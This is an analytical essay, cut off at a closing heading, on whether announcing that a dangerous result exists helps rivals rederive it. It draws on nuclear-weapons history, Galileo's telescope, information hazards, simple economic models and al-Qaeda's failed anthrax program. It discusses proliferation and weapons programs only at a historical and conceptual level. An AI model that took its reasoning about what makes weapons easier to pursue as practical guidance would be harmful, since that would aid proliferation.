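# Does revealing that a dangerous result exists give most of it away?

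## What counts as revealing only that a result exists

People who work on dangerous technology sometimes achieve something they do not want others to copy, such as a new kind of weapon or a way into widely used software. They can keep quiet, publish everything, or announce that they have achieved the result while withholding the concept, the method and the working product. The third option is existence-only disclosure.

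Announcing only that a result exists can warn the people at risk and give governments time to prepare, and it seems to leave rivals with nothing to copy. People have long disagreed about whether it does leave them with nothing. Galileo argued in 1623 that such news only prompts people to start work. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in 1950 that the largest single piece of information about the atomic bomb was that it could be built.

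The dispute concerns secrets that outsiders can work out for themselves. The physicist Louis Ridenour distinguished these from other secrets in testimony to a US Senate committee in February 1946, reproduced in *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter of a manual by the US classification officer Arvin Quist. If Ridenour thinks of a number and keeps it to himself, nobody else can find it. If he knows how much uranium a bomb needs and keeps that to himself, he is only telling his listener that "you must find it out for yourself, without my help". The amount is a fact of nature, and a competent team with the right materials can measure it. Rederivation is when a rival reaches a result this way, by its own work and without getting the method from anyone.

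Much of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, so some physics and law is needed to follow it. In a fission bomb, neutrons split the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei in a chain reaction that escalates almost instantly. The fuel is hard to get because only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs, and plutonium has to be made in a reactor. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the American effort took six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb and cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to force light nuclei, forms of hydrogen, to fuse, which can release far more energy.

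Restricted Data is the American legal category for nuclear weapons information. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. This information is secret from its creation, whoever creates it, even if no official has marked it. The US government relied on this in 1979 when it went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

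### The ladder of disclosure

A team that is "withholding how" can still reveal different amounts about its result, and these can be ranked from least to most. Suppose a small company has made an ice cream that does not melt in the sun.

| Rung | What the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Existence | "We have made an ice cream that does not melt in the sun." |
| Performance figures | It keeps its shape for three hours at 30°C and costs no more than the ordinary kind. |
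| Concept | A plant extract stops the fat and the water from separating. |
| Method | The recipe, with quantities, temperatures and the order of the steps. |
| Working product | A tub of it, which a rival can sell or take to a laboratory. |

Revealing only that a result exists includes the bare claim that it has been achieved, and can include performance figures, since a figure for cost or speed is neither a concept nor a method. Most announcements give some figure because a bare claim is unimpressive. The boundary between a bare claim and one with figures is awkward because even a figure can guide a rival's search. For example, if a company announces a new ice cream with a low price, a rival has a reason to stop testing expensive ingredients.

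Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, comes close to revealing only that a flaw exists. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw to the company responsible, the team would publish the company's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline for a fix expires. A typical entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* records a report to Ittiam Systems about its video software libhevc on October 29, 2026, with a deadline of January 27, 2027. The entry doesn't describe the flaw or indicate how severe it is. The security writer Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the policy in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), partly because notices that leave out severity could cause needless panic. Severity is a performance figure, and omitting it here can harm the people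 the notice is meant to help.

Officials who classify information make similar distinctions. In *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, another chapter of the manual, Quist lists ten ways in which a disclosure can help an adversary. One is "indicating what can be achieved", and his example is the fact that an atomic bomb will work. Separate entries cover the principle behind an achievement, the methods that work or fail, the key operating parameters and the detailed know-how. Quist adds that a government should sometimes classify even its interest in an area, before it has any result to hide.

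The upper rungs are less strictly ordered than they appear in the table. Someone can own the tub of ice cream without knowing how to make another, or have the recipe and still fail for lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies study of how American research was reaching the Soviet Union, concluded that scientific concepts have little practical use without the manufacturing "recipe", and that know-how rarely passes well in writing or in short conversations, because learning it takes long, hands-on work beside people who already have it.

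Yet the same report, in a passage that Quist quotes, says that "the most important fact about a technology is probably its very existence". Both remarks can be true, because knowing that something exists mostly affects whether a rival starts work in earnest, while know-how mostly affects whether the rival finishes. We would need to measure both effects in a common unit to say which matters more.

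### What "most of it" could mean

"Most of it" might mean most of the pages in the file, or most of the clever ideas. Neither is much use to a team deciding whether to speak. What the team needs to know is how much sooner and more cheaply a rival will get there, and the measure that fits is the share of the rival's expected time and cost that the news removes:

share removed = (expected amount before the news − expected amount after it) ÷ expected amount before the news

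If a rival would have needed ten years to reach the result and now needs four, the news that it exists has removed 60 percent of the time, which is most of it. If the rival still needs eight years, the news has removed 20 percent.

Time in that formula has to be counted from the day of the announcement to the day the rival has the result, including any years in which the rival would not have been trying. Otherwise the measure misses cases where the news prompts the attempt. For a rival that might never have tried, "expected time" makes sense only up to some horizon, say thirty years. Time and cost also need separate answers, because one can fall while the other rises. For example, a government that learns a weapon is possible may spend twice as much to get it in half the time.

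How much a disclosure gives away also depends on what the rival already knows. The United States keeps some methods of enriching uranium secret even though, as Quist notes, the Soviet Union mastered such techniques long ago. Publishing them would have saved a country without the bomb a great deal of work, but the Soviet Union little.

Governments have used yardsticks of this kind. In 1945 the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, set rules for what could go into the Smyth Report, their public account of the work. Under one rule, the report could include a fact if a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. Quist knows of no other numerical threshold of this kind, and notes that it assumes the principles are already known and only fairly routine measurement remains.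 The rule did not cover whether to reveal that a bomb works.

Quist also cites a 1977 estimate for a warhead designed to attack hardened targets. The United States spent about $10 million developing it, and an adversary who knew the successful technical approach could have done so for about $2 million. By the measure above, the approach was worth 80 percent of the cost. But an approach is a concept, perhaps with some of the method, so a rival who had heard only that the warhead existed would presumably have saved less. Wiener's side and Galileo's side disagree about how much less.

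The existence of a result can be an important secret even when it is a negligible part of the information being kept secret. The answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well have gone either way is worth one bit, while a single page of plain text takes up around 20,000 bits in ordinary computer storage. Ord calls the feasibility of atomic weapons "just a single bit of information" but still ranks it among the most important secrets of the whole project. Governments did not know whether the bomb would take years or decades, or how much it would cost. Ord compares their position to an auction in which every bidder pays and a bidder who falls short gets nothing back.

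Learning only that a result exists can be enough to make a government pursue it. Suppose a weapon is worth $10 billion to a government and would cost $2 billion to develop, all of it wasted if the weapon proves impossible. The government initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the weapon is feasible. An attempt is then worth 10 percent of $10 billion, or $1 billion, which is less than it would cost, so the government doesn't try. Then a rival announces that it has the weapon. The government now puts the chance at nearly 100 percent, which makes an attempt worth almost $10 billion, so it starts the project.

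If the government's prior is 50 percent instead, the attempt is already worth $5 billion and would go ahead without the announcement. The news may reassure some people, but it doesn't change the decision. It would do so only if it moved the rival's estimate past the point where trying becomes worthwhile, which is 20 percent here, and you can't tell from the number of bits whether it will.

### What the news can do

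The effect Wiener had in mind, raising a rival's estimate of feasibility, is strongest where serious people doubt that the thing can be done. It is very weak for software flaws. Willis defends Project Zero's notices partly by arguing that the mere existence of vulnerabilities is "neither surprising nor alarming", since everyone accepts that any moderately complex system has some. An attacker is almost certain that flaws exist before the notice appears, so the notice reveals almost nothing about feasibility.

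News of existence can also draw attention to a goal that nobody was pursuing. Other ice cream makers may never have doubted that a non-melting kind was possible; the question had simply not come up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this effect a name in a catalogue of the ways in which true information can do harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, separates three kinds that bear on disclosure:

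- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The thought of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public.

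Attention hazards arise because there are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search for the promising ones. Anyone who points those out does part of the adversary's search. Project Zero's notices carry a little of this risk because they name the product.

Bostrom classes the "mere demonstration" that something is possible as an idea hazard. The fit is slightly awkward, because a demonstration need not convey any idea of how the thing works, while the fission example belongs much higher on the ladder, with concepts. Grouping the two together does no harm for most purposes, but here it would hide the difference in dispute.

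An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may also infer that it is valuable and look harder, as Bostrom points out. American secrecy rules make some allowance for this. Under NASA's classification rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials should classify the existence of a piece of equipment if knowing about it would defeat the purpose of keeping the rest secret. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification across the US government, allows an agency to refuse to confirm or deny that it holds certain records when their existence is itself classified, as FOIA Advisor explains. The refusal protects the secret only if the agency also gives it when it has no such records.

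The remaining effect is to rule out approaches. Research is expensive partly because some approaches absorb effort and cannot succeed, so a rival who learns which ones to skip saves time and money. Learning only that a result exists helps little with this, because it shows that something works without ruling out any particular approach. One added detail can help much more.

Ord describes a case from the Soviet program. A reactor needs a moderator, a substance such as graphite that slows neutrons down so that they split more nuclei. Soviet physicists had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, and in 1940 they correctly worked out that it would run only on enriched uranium. They had no practical way of making that, so reactors looked out of reach. In 1943 their spies found that the Americans and the British were working on reactors fueled with natural uranium. This ruled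 out an even mixture, so the Soviet physicists considered uneven arrangements and almost immediately found the right one, a lattice of uranium lumps set in the moderator. They didn't need to be told about the lattice, but they did need to know that the fuel was natural uranium. If the spies had reported only that the Americans and the British were working on reactors, the physicists could have gone on assuming that the fuel was enriched.

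## The case that existence is most of the secret

Wiener thought that learning a result exists helps a rival a great deal, even though it rules out no particular approach. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) treated science as an attempt to decode nature. People who send secret messages sometimes mix in meaningless strings of characters to confuse interceptors. A codebreaker who has worked on one of these strings for a month can't tell whether the key is hard to find or doesn't exist. Wiener therefore argued that the most important thing for a codebreaker to know about a message is that it isn't gibberish.

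Wiener then applied this to physics. Scientists who take up a problem like the atomic bomb don't at first know whether it can be solved. Once they know it can, their whole attitude changes. In the book's 1954 revision, Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows this is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

The last step in the argument is that the necessary skills are common. Wiener held that able scientists and good laboratories were so widespread that, once everyone knew a bomb was possible, people anywhere could build one more or less independently in "merely a few years". He concluded that the only secret about the bomb the United States might have kept was that it was possible, and that the Americans had given this away without hesitation. He dismissed the idea that American "know-how" would keep the country ahead. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, the Italian Enrico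 Fermi and the Hungarian Leo Szilard had all worked on the bomb, and it took the Nazi threat to bring such a group together.

During the war, an equation that Wiener had helped to solve came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. Secrecy kept the projects from learning from one another, so they needed the equivalent of three independent discoveries. Wiener estimated the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more. The story supports his claim that talent is widespread, but it fits less well with the fifty percent figure, because the teams succeeded without hearing that anyone else had an answer.

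### What the fifty percent could mean

Wiener doesn't derive the fifty percent figure, and it doesn't follow from the rest of his argument. Even if rivals need only a few years after the news, we can't tell what share of the time it saved them without knowing how long they would have taken otherwise.

His claim that existence is the largest single piece of information also doesn't show that existence is most of the secret, since the largest piece can still be a small part of the whole.

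The comparison with codebreaking has a limit too. Suppose a cipher has a million possible keys and the codebreaker can only try them one at a time. Knowing that the message is genuine doesn't rule out any keys, but it does stop the codebreaker from giving up after half a million failures. So the comparison is a good argument that knowing a result exists makes people persist. How much that matters depends on how likely they were to give up or never start.

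Wiener himself thought secrecy could only delay rivals. He pointed out that a code for battlefield orders is good enough if it holds for an hour or two, because the orders are out of date by then. He thought scientific secrets also lose their value, because knowledge keeps advancing elsewhere. On this view, hiding the existence of a result is worthwhile if the delay is long enough to be useful, even though rivals will eventually find the result themselves.

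### The size of the stake

Ord's version of the argument is about money. His auction comparison helps explain why a government might hold back from something its own scientists think is possible in principle. According to Ord, many scientists were at first unsure whether to pursue the bomb, because separating uranium-235 seemed to need an impossibly large industry.

Most of the money also had to be spent before the plants produced anything, so a government that lost confidence halfway through would have been left with unfinished plants. About two thirds of American spending went on building facilities and one third on running them. At the gaseous diffusion plant, which separated uranium-235 by pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers, construction made up 89 percent of the cost.

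Suppose a weapon is worth $8 billion to a government that doesn't know what it will cost. The government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that $1 billion will be enough, a 30 percent chance that it will take $4 billion and a 60 percent chance that it will take $20 billion. Staking $1 billion buys a 10 percent chance of the weapon, which is worth $0.8 billion. Staking $4 billion buys a 40 percent chance, worth $3.2 billion. Staking $20 billion guarantees the weapon but costs more than it is worth. Every stake loses money on average, so the government doesn't try to build the weapon.

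Then a rival announces that it has the weapon, and everyone knows that this rival can't have spent more than $5 billion. That rules out the $20 billion case. Spending $4 billion is now certain to yield something worth $8 billion, so the government goes ahead. The announcement didn't include a cost, but the government worked out a limit from what it already knew about the rival's means.

This is why a single bit of information can matter so much in Ord's account. He gives the example of the Soviet Union, which expanded its program immediately after Hiroshima. The effect is weaker when the announcer is much richer than the listener. A small country that hears of a superpower's success learns that a superpower can build the weapon, which may not help it decide whether to try.

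### A model of giving up

Ord also compares the governments' position to a war of attrition, in which each side uses up resources for as long as it stays in and can give up at any time. Suppose a rival's effort uses 10 units of resources a year, and the result is worth 100 of the same units. If the result is feasible, the rival succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the chance that it still has nothing after t years is e^(−0.2t). That is 82 percent after one year and 37 percent after five, and the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.2, or five years. If the result isn't feasible, the rival will get nothing however long it works.

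If a rival gives feasibility a probability of p, a year of effort earns it p × 0.2 × 100 on average and costs 10. The effort is therefore worthwhile only while p is above 10 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 0.5. A rival below that level has no reason to continue in the hope that its prospects will look better later, because further failure can only make it more doubtful.

The speed at which doubt grows follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing probabilities in response to evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the result is feasible divided by the probability that it isn't:

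odds after t years of failure = starting odds × e^(−0.2t)

The rival gives up when the odds fall to 1, which is the same as a probability of 0.5.

A rival with a prior of 0.3 never starts, because its effort would earn 6 a year on average and cost 10. A rival with a prior of 0.8 starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the result is feasible. It quits when those odds fall to 1, which takes ln 4 ÷ 0.2, or about 6.9 years. If the result is feasible, the chance of failing for that long is 1 in 4, so the rival has a 75 percent chance of succeeding before it quits. A rival with a prior of 0.95 starts with odds of 19 to 1. By the same calculation, it holds out for about 14.7 years and has an 18 in 19 chance of success, or about 95 percent.

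Now someone announces the result, and all three rivals believe it. Failure no longer discourages them, so the first one starts work and none of them quits. They still need five years on average.

We can express this as the share of a rival's time that the news saves. For the table, we assume that the result is feasible and cap the time at 30 years, so a rival that gives up without succeeding counts as taking 30.

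| Prior | What the rival does without the news | Average years without the news | Average years with the news | Share of time removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never starts | 30 | 5 | 83% |
| 0.8 | Quits after 6.9 years | 9.5 | 5 | 48% |
| 0.95 | Quits after 14.7 years | 5.5 | 5 | 10% |

So the same announcement can save a rival most of its time or very little of it, depending on how much the rival doubted beforehand. The figure for the rival at 0.8 is close to Wiener's fifty percent only by coincidence, since it drops to 30 percent with a horizon of 20 years instead of 30.

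The news makes these rivals spend more rather than saving them money. The rival at 0.8 would have spent 37.5 on average before succeeding or quitting, and after the news it spends 50 because it no longer quits. The rival at 0.3 would have spent nothing and now also spends 50. They are willing to spend more because they now expect to succeed.

Wiener's case is weaker when the result is more valuable. If the result is worth 1,000 instead of 100, effort is worthwhile at any probability above 0.05. The rival at 0.3 now starts without any announcement, works for up to 10.5 years before giving up, and has an 88 percent chance of success. The news cuts this rival's time by about a quarter, instead of 83 percent. A government that wants a weapon badly enough will try even when success is unlikely, so proof of feasibility may make the least difference for the results that governments want most.

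Teams sometimes abandon things that would have worked. During the war, American, British and Soviet teams all tried to separate uranium with centrifuges, which spin a gas so that the heavier atoms collect towards the outside. All of them gave up after practical trouble. Ord recounts that small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got centrifuges working after the war, using fairly minor innovations and existing engineering, and that these were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. He thinks the wartime American and Soviet teams settled on a basic design too early and only tinkered with it. If they had heard that somebody's centrifuge worked, they might have gone back and rethought the design, though they would still have had to find out what to change.

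### Which approach to try

In the model, the news can't speed up the work itself because the success rate stays at 0.2 a year. But much research is more like trying one approach after another, and a rival can save time by skipping some. Suppose there are ten approaches, each takes a year to test, exactly one works, and the rival has no idea which. The rival is equally likely to finish in any year from the first to the tenth, so it takes an average of (1 + 2 + … + 10) ÷ 10, or 5.5 years. If it can narrow the list to three, the average falls by 64 percent to (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3, or 2 years.

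Knowing only that the result exists doesn't rule out any of the ten approaches for a rival that already believed one of them would work. But if the rival had doubts, each failure now raises its confidence in the remaining approaches by more than it would have before. Suppose two teams have each tried nine of the ten approaches and failed. One knows that an answer exists, so it is certain that the tenth will work. The other began by thinking there was a 50 percent chance that none would work, which left 5 percent for each approach. After nine failures, it gives the tenth a chance of 5 in 55, or 1 in 11.

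I think this big difference in attitude is the best defense of Wiener's remark, but the difference builds up slowly. When the two teams chose their first approach, one gave it a 10 percent chance and the other 5 percent.

A rival that knows who made the announcement can also narrow its list of possible approaches. If six people got the result in four months, the rival can cross off every approach that needs a large factory or ten years of data, even though the team has disclosed neither its concept nor its method. A team that wants to reveal only that a result exists therefore has a reason to keep quiet about its size, its budget and how long the work took.

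### Races between rivals

Economists have studied a similar problem in races between firms. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modeled firms that don't know how hard a project is. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, the other falls behind and is less likely to win. But it also learns that the project may be easier than it thought, which Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" Choi says earlier models left out this second effect.

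Such news matters because firms become discouraged without it. In *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms become more pessimistic as time passes without success, so they cut their investment and may leave the race. The rivals at 0.8 and 0.95 follow a cruder version of this pattern, working at full effort until they stop. If real rivals wind down gradually, an announcement could speed up a project that was still active but underfunded, and the model of giving up would miss that gain.

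A rival's silence can also be informative. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, studied two firms working on a first stage that is either feasible or impossible. Each firm pays a running cost, can quit, and can keep a success secret. As long as both would announce a success immediately, each treats the other's silence as a second failure, and its doubt grows twice as fast. With the numbers used earlier, a rival's estimate of the probability that the stage is feasible would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 after about 3.5 years instead of 6.9.

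Song and Zhao find that a firm announces its solution if it succeeds early but hides it if it succeeds later, hoping that its opponent will soon give up. This strategy is close to what Wiener's argument would recommend, since hiding a success is most useful when the other side is about to quit. But in their model, a firm that discloses its success also hands over the solution, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of secrecy comes from hiding only the fact that a solution exists.

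News of a dangerous result can speed up even a rival that has no doubt the result is feasible. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning without technical instructions or performance figures. Advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a competitor that reads the warning infers that the laboratory may be well ahead. If the competitor thinks it can still catch up, it may make its next investment sooner.

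The competitor discounts the warning because the laboratories with the most to lose from being chased are the most likely to stay silent. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 70 percent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, compared with only 60 percent of those that publish a warning. The competitor still speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the model, so they don't show how often real competitors would react.

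Ding notes that news of the laboratory's progress would instead discourage the competitor from investing if the laboratory's lead were too large to overcome. This effect matters most in a contest with a single winner, such as a patent race. It is probably weaker with weapons, because the second country to build an atomic bomb still gains the weapon.

### Drawing attention to a goal

The rivals in these models have already thought of the goal and are deciding how hard to pursue it, whereas attention hazards concern people who haven't thought of it yet. Bostrom points out that defenders who concentrate on viral attacks may signal to an adversary that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better the defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

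There is some direct evidence that this has happened. On April 15, 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee, about a book he was reading on chemical and biological weapons. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, despite the weapons' extreme danger, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies, he explained, kept warning how simply people could make such weapons from materials that were easy to get. The two men started a weapons program the following month.

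Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, then the US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to mislead him, so I take the message seriously, but it doesn't settle where al-Qaeda's interest came from. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, traced it to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Bin Laden had also called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, before al-Zawahiri wrote. Perhaps al-Qaeda already wanted some weapon of this kind, and the warnings influenced which one it pursued.

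The existence of such weapons had already been public for decades. The warnings added a claim about how easy the weapons were to make, and al-Zawahiri singled that claim out. On the ladder of disclosure, it is closer to a performance figure than to a bare statement of existence, and it may have attracted him more than the weapons' existence did.

Al-Qaeda's biological weapons program began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest approach, so al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor was still at work in Kandahar when the American-led invasion of 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. Al-Qaeda had believed Western officials who said that these weapons were simple to make, but it didn't find them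 simple to make.

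## The case that most of the work remains

Western warnings got al-Zawahiri started, but he still had nearly all of the work to do. Galileo, defending his own reputation, had argued long before that most of the work remains after someone learns a result exists. Orazio Grassi, a Jesuit writing as Lothario Sarsi, had called the telescope Galileo's "foster child" because Galileo had heard of a Dutch instrument before he built one.

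In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo Galilei considered the objection that knowing a goal is real, and that you aren't attempting the impossible, might be a great help, so that he would never have found the answer without the news. He replied that the news gave him "the will to apply my mind to the matter", and that otherwise he might never have thought about it. Beyond that, he didn't believe such news could make an invention any easier.

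Galileo argued that working out how to build a telescope after hearing that one existed was harder than inventing the first one. He wrote that solving a stated problem takes reasoning, whereas someone can stumble on the solution to a problem nobody has posed. According to him, the Dutch spectacle maker had happened to look through two lenses at once.

### One night's reasoning

Galileo wrote that he was in Venice when he heard that someone had given Count Maurice of Nassau a glass that made distant objects look near. He went home to Padua, solved the problem that night and built the instrument the next day. His reasoning went as follows:

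1. The device has either one glass or more than one.
2. A single glass is convex (thicker in the middle), concave (thinner in the middle) or flat on both sides. A flat glass changes nothing, a concave one makes things look smaller, and a convex one makes them look larger but blurred. So one glass isn't enough.
3. With two glasses, a flat one would still contribute nothing.
4. That leaves a convex glass with a concave one. He tried this, and it worked.

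Galileo had only three pairs of lenses to try. Convex, concave and flat glass make six possible pairs, and ruling out flat glass leaves three: two convex, two concave, or one of each. Two of these three make a telescope. Galileo went straight to one of each and skipped the two convex lenses, which also work but turn the image upside down. We can't infer much from this about problems with thousands of candidates.

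The list was also short because the news included the detail that a spectacle maker had done it with glass. *The origins of the telescope*, edited by van Helden, Dupré and colleagues (2010), reports that Italians who wanted to see distant things had put their hopes in large concave mirrors. Galileo had studied such mirrors himself. They were a dead end at the time, because a mirror needs a much more accurate shape than a lens. The detail about glass pointed away from mirrors, much as the news about natural uranium later pointed Soviet physicists away from an even mixture.

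Galileo may have known much more than that. His friend Paolo Sarpi, a Venetian theologian, had read about the Dutch instrument by November 1608. Sarpi had heard too many stories of miraculous optical devices to be convinced, so he decided to wait until he could see one. On July 21, 1609, he wrote to a correspondent in Paris that a spyglass had reached Italy, and that he admired the invention but thought it useless in war.

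Mario Biagioli, one of the historians in the volume, argues that Sarpi had tested the instrument by then, and that Galileo was probably in Venice at about the same time. He concludes that Galileo got at least a detailed description and perhaps saw the instrument itself. No surviving document proves this. That August, a diplomat's secretary reported gossip to the same effect, but he disliked Galileo.

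The four steps in Galileo's reasoning also leave out covering part of the lens. Measurements of old spectacle lenses suggest that only the central centimeter was accurate enough for a telescope, so the maker had to cover the rest. Galileo claimed that knowing about the telescope made the discovery harder, which Biagioli calls "a bit of a stretch".

In 1608, officials in the Dutch province of Zeeland warned that people would try to copy the telescope once they knew it existed, especially after seeing the shape of the tube.

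### Archytas's dove

Galileo's second argument was a challenge to critics who thought that knowing something can be done is a great help in doing it. He told them to read histories, where they would learn that Archytas, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, made a dove that flew, that Archimedes made a mirror that started fires at a great distance, and that others lit fires that burned forever. If the critics were right, he argued, they could easily work out how to build these things by reasoning about them.

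The joke is fair, because people had heard about the dove for some two thousand years without learning from the story how to make one. But few of them can have trusted the story much, and a fire that burns forever is impossible. When nobody follows up a report like that, we can't tell whether knowing only that a result exists is useless or whether nobody believed the report. Sarpi had a true report and still waited months, which shows how much belief matters.

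### Waiting, searching and making

Galileo's distinction between the will and the solution is easier to judge if we divide a rival's time into three parts: waiting before it tries in earnest, searching for the concept, and making something that works well. Suppose these take two, three and five years. If learning that the result exists removes only the waiting, it saves two years out of ten, or 20 percent. If the rival would have waited 20 years instead of two, the same news saves 20 years out of 28, or 71 percent, but eight years of work remain in both cases.

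Galileo conceded more than he seems to have noticed. If he might never have thought of the telescope without the news, and worked out how to build one in a night after hearing it, the news saved him almost all of the time. Spectacle makers had been able to grind good enough lenses since the early sixteenth century, so Europe had gone most of a century without the telescope. Galileo was arguing about how much credit he deserved, and he could be right about that even though the Dutch had lost most of their lead by letting the news out.

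Galileo's lens making is better evidence that most of the work remains, because a rumor from the Netherlands that the telescope existed couldn't have spared him any of it. By late August 1609 he had an instrument that magnified eight or nine times, about the limit with spectacle lenses. To go further he had to learn to grind his own, and a shopping list from that winter includes artillery balls for shaping the glass. Van Helden and colleagues recount that he made 60 to 100 main lenses over about eight months, and only a handful were good enough to show what he had discovered in the sky.

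### Skill that nobody wrote down

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, researchers at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that the world could, in a sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. They summarized the argument for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Physics textbooks will survive, they wrote, but designing a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which disappears if the people who have it die without training successors. Anyone who wanted the bomb after that would have to go through something like the original invention again.

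Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, eventually needed several thousand people, although physicists had expected design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner had advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join because the job would be too simple. Even with a spy's sketch, measurements and detailed description of an American bomb, the Soviet Union took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer to make a bomb, although several of its scientists had worked on the American one.

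If rivals took that long even with the method, they would presumably take at least as long knowing only that it could be done. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skill, because both countries also had to produce plutonium. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this took a massive effort in a Soviet Union wrecked by war. They also accept that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

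The will that Galileo talked about is only one of many things a country needs to get the bomb. An announcement supplies none of the following, which Dennis also lists in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, institutions that can run a huge construction project, and somewhere to test.

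The United States has had trouble repeating its own work. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American warheads. The government made it in the 1980s and later dismantled the plant. In 2000 it began a program to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration no longer knew how to make the material, because it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million.

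A Los Alamos journal explained part of the trouble, as reported in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Staff rebuilt the process from historical records, but their Fogbank came out purer than the original, and the warhead needed the impurity. They had to change the process to put it back. The original makers presumably never wrote this down because they didn't know it mattered. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The need for the impurity had not been formulated, but it could have been if anyone had recognized it.

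Fogbank is a popular example but weak evidence. The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe, in answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It blamed the difficulty of building a production line from scratch, made worse by retirements. GAO put much of the blame on management. The new plant opened about a year late, almost exactly matching the warhead's delay. Only $22 million of the $69 million went on fixing Fogbank production, while $23 million went on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant on standby.

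The Navy also wanted the NNSA to use the same material as before, because it had worked in nuclear tests, whereas a rival could use anything that worked. When the NNSA finally pursued a substitute seriously in 2007, it expected to approve one by the end of 2009. Lost skill makes exact copying hard, but it doesn't necessarily make rederivation as hard.

### Whether skill matters for discovery

Wiener's side can accept all of this and reply that the need for tacit knowledge mainly slows production. On this view, a rival that learns the result exists can still find the concept quickly, even if it then takes years to build the plants and machine the parts.

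An American experiment in the 1960s gives this reply some support. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a credible design for a plutonium bomb. They worked only on paper, so the experiment didn't test whether they could build it. They also started almost twenty years after Hiroshima, when public sources contained far more than the fact that a bomb existed.

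The reply works less well when the discovery requires hands-on skill. Soviet physicists reported that their sapphire crystals kept vibrating for an extraordinarily long time. Western laboratories had this result and a performance figure, and they weren't trying to manufacture anything, but they still took about twenty years to repeat the measurement. Collins (2001), who watched researchers at Glasgow University working on it, attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

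So the argument from skill is strong for laboratory work and heavy industry, but weaker for results that someone can work out on paper, such as a proof or a cipher. For those results, anyone who agrees with Galileo that most of the work remains needs to show that finding the concept is itself hard.

### Known for centuries

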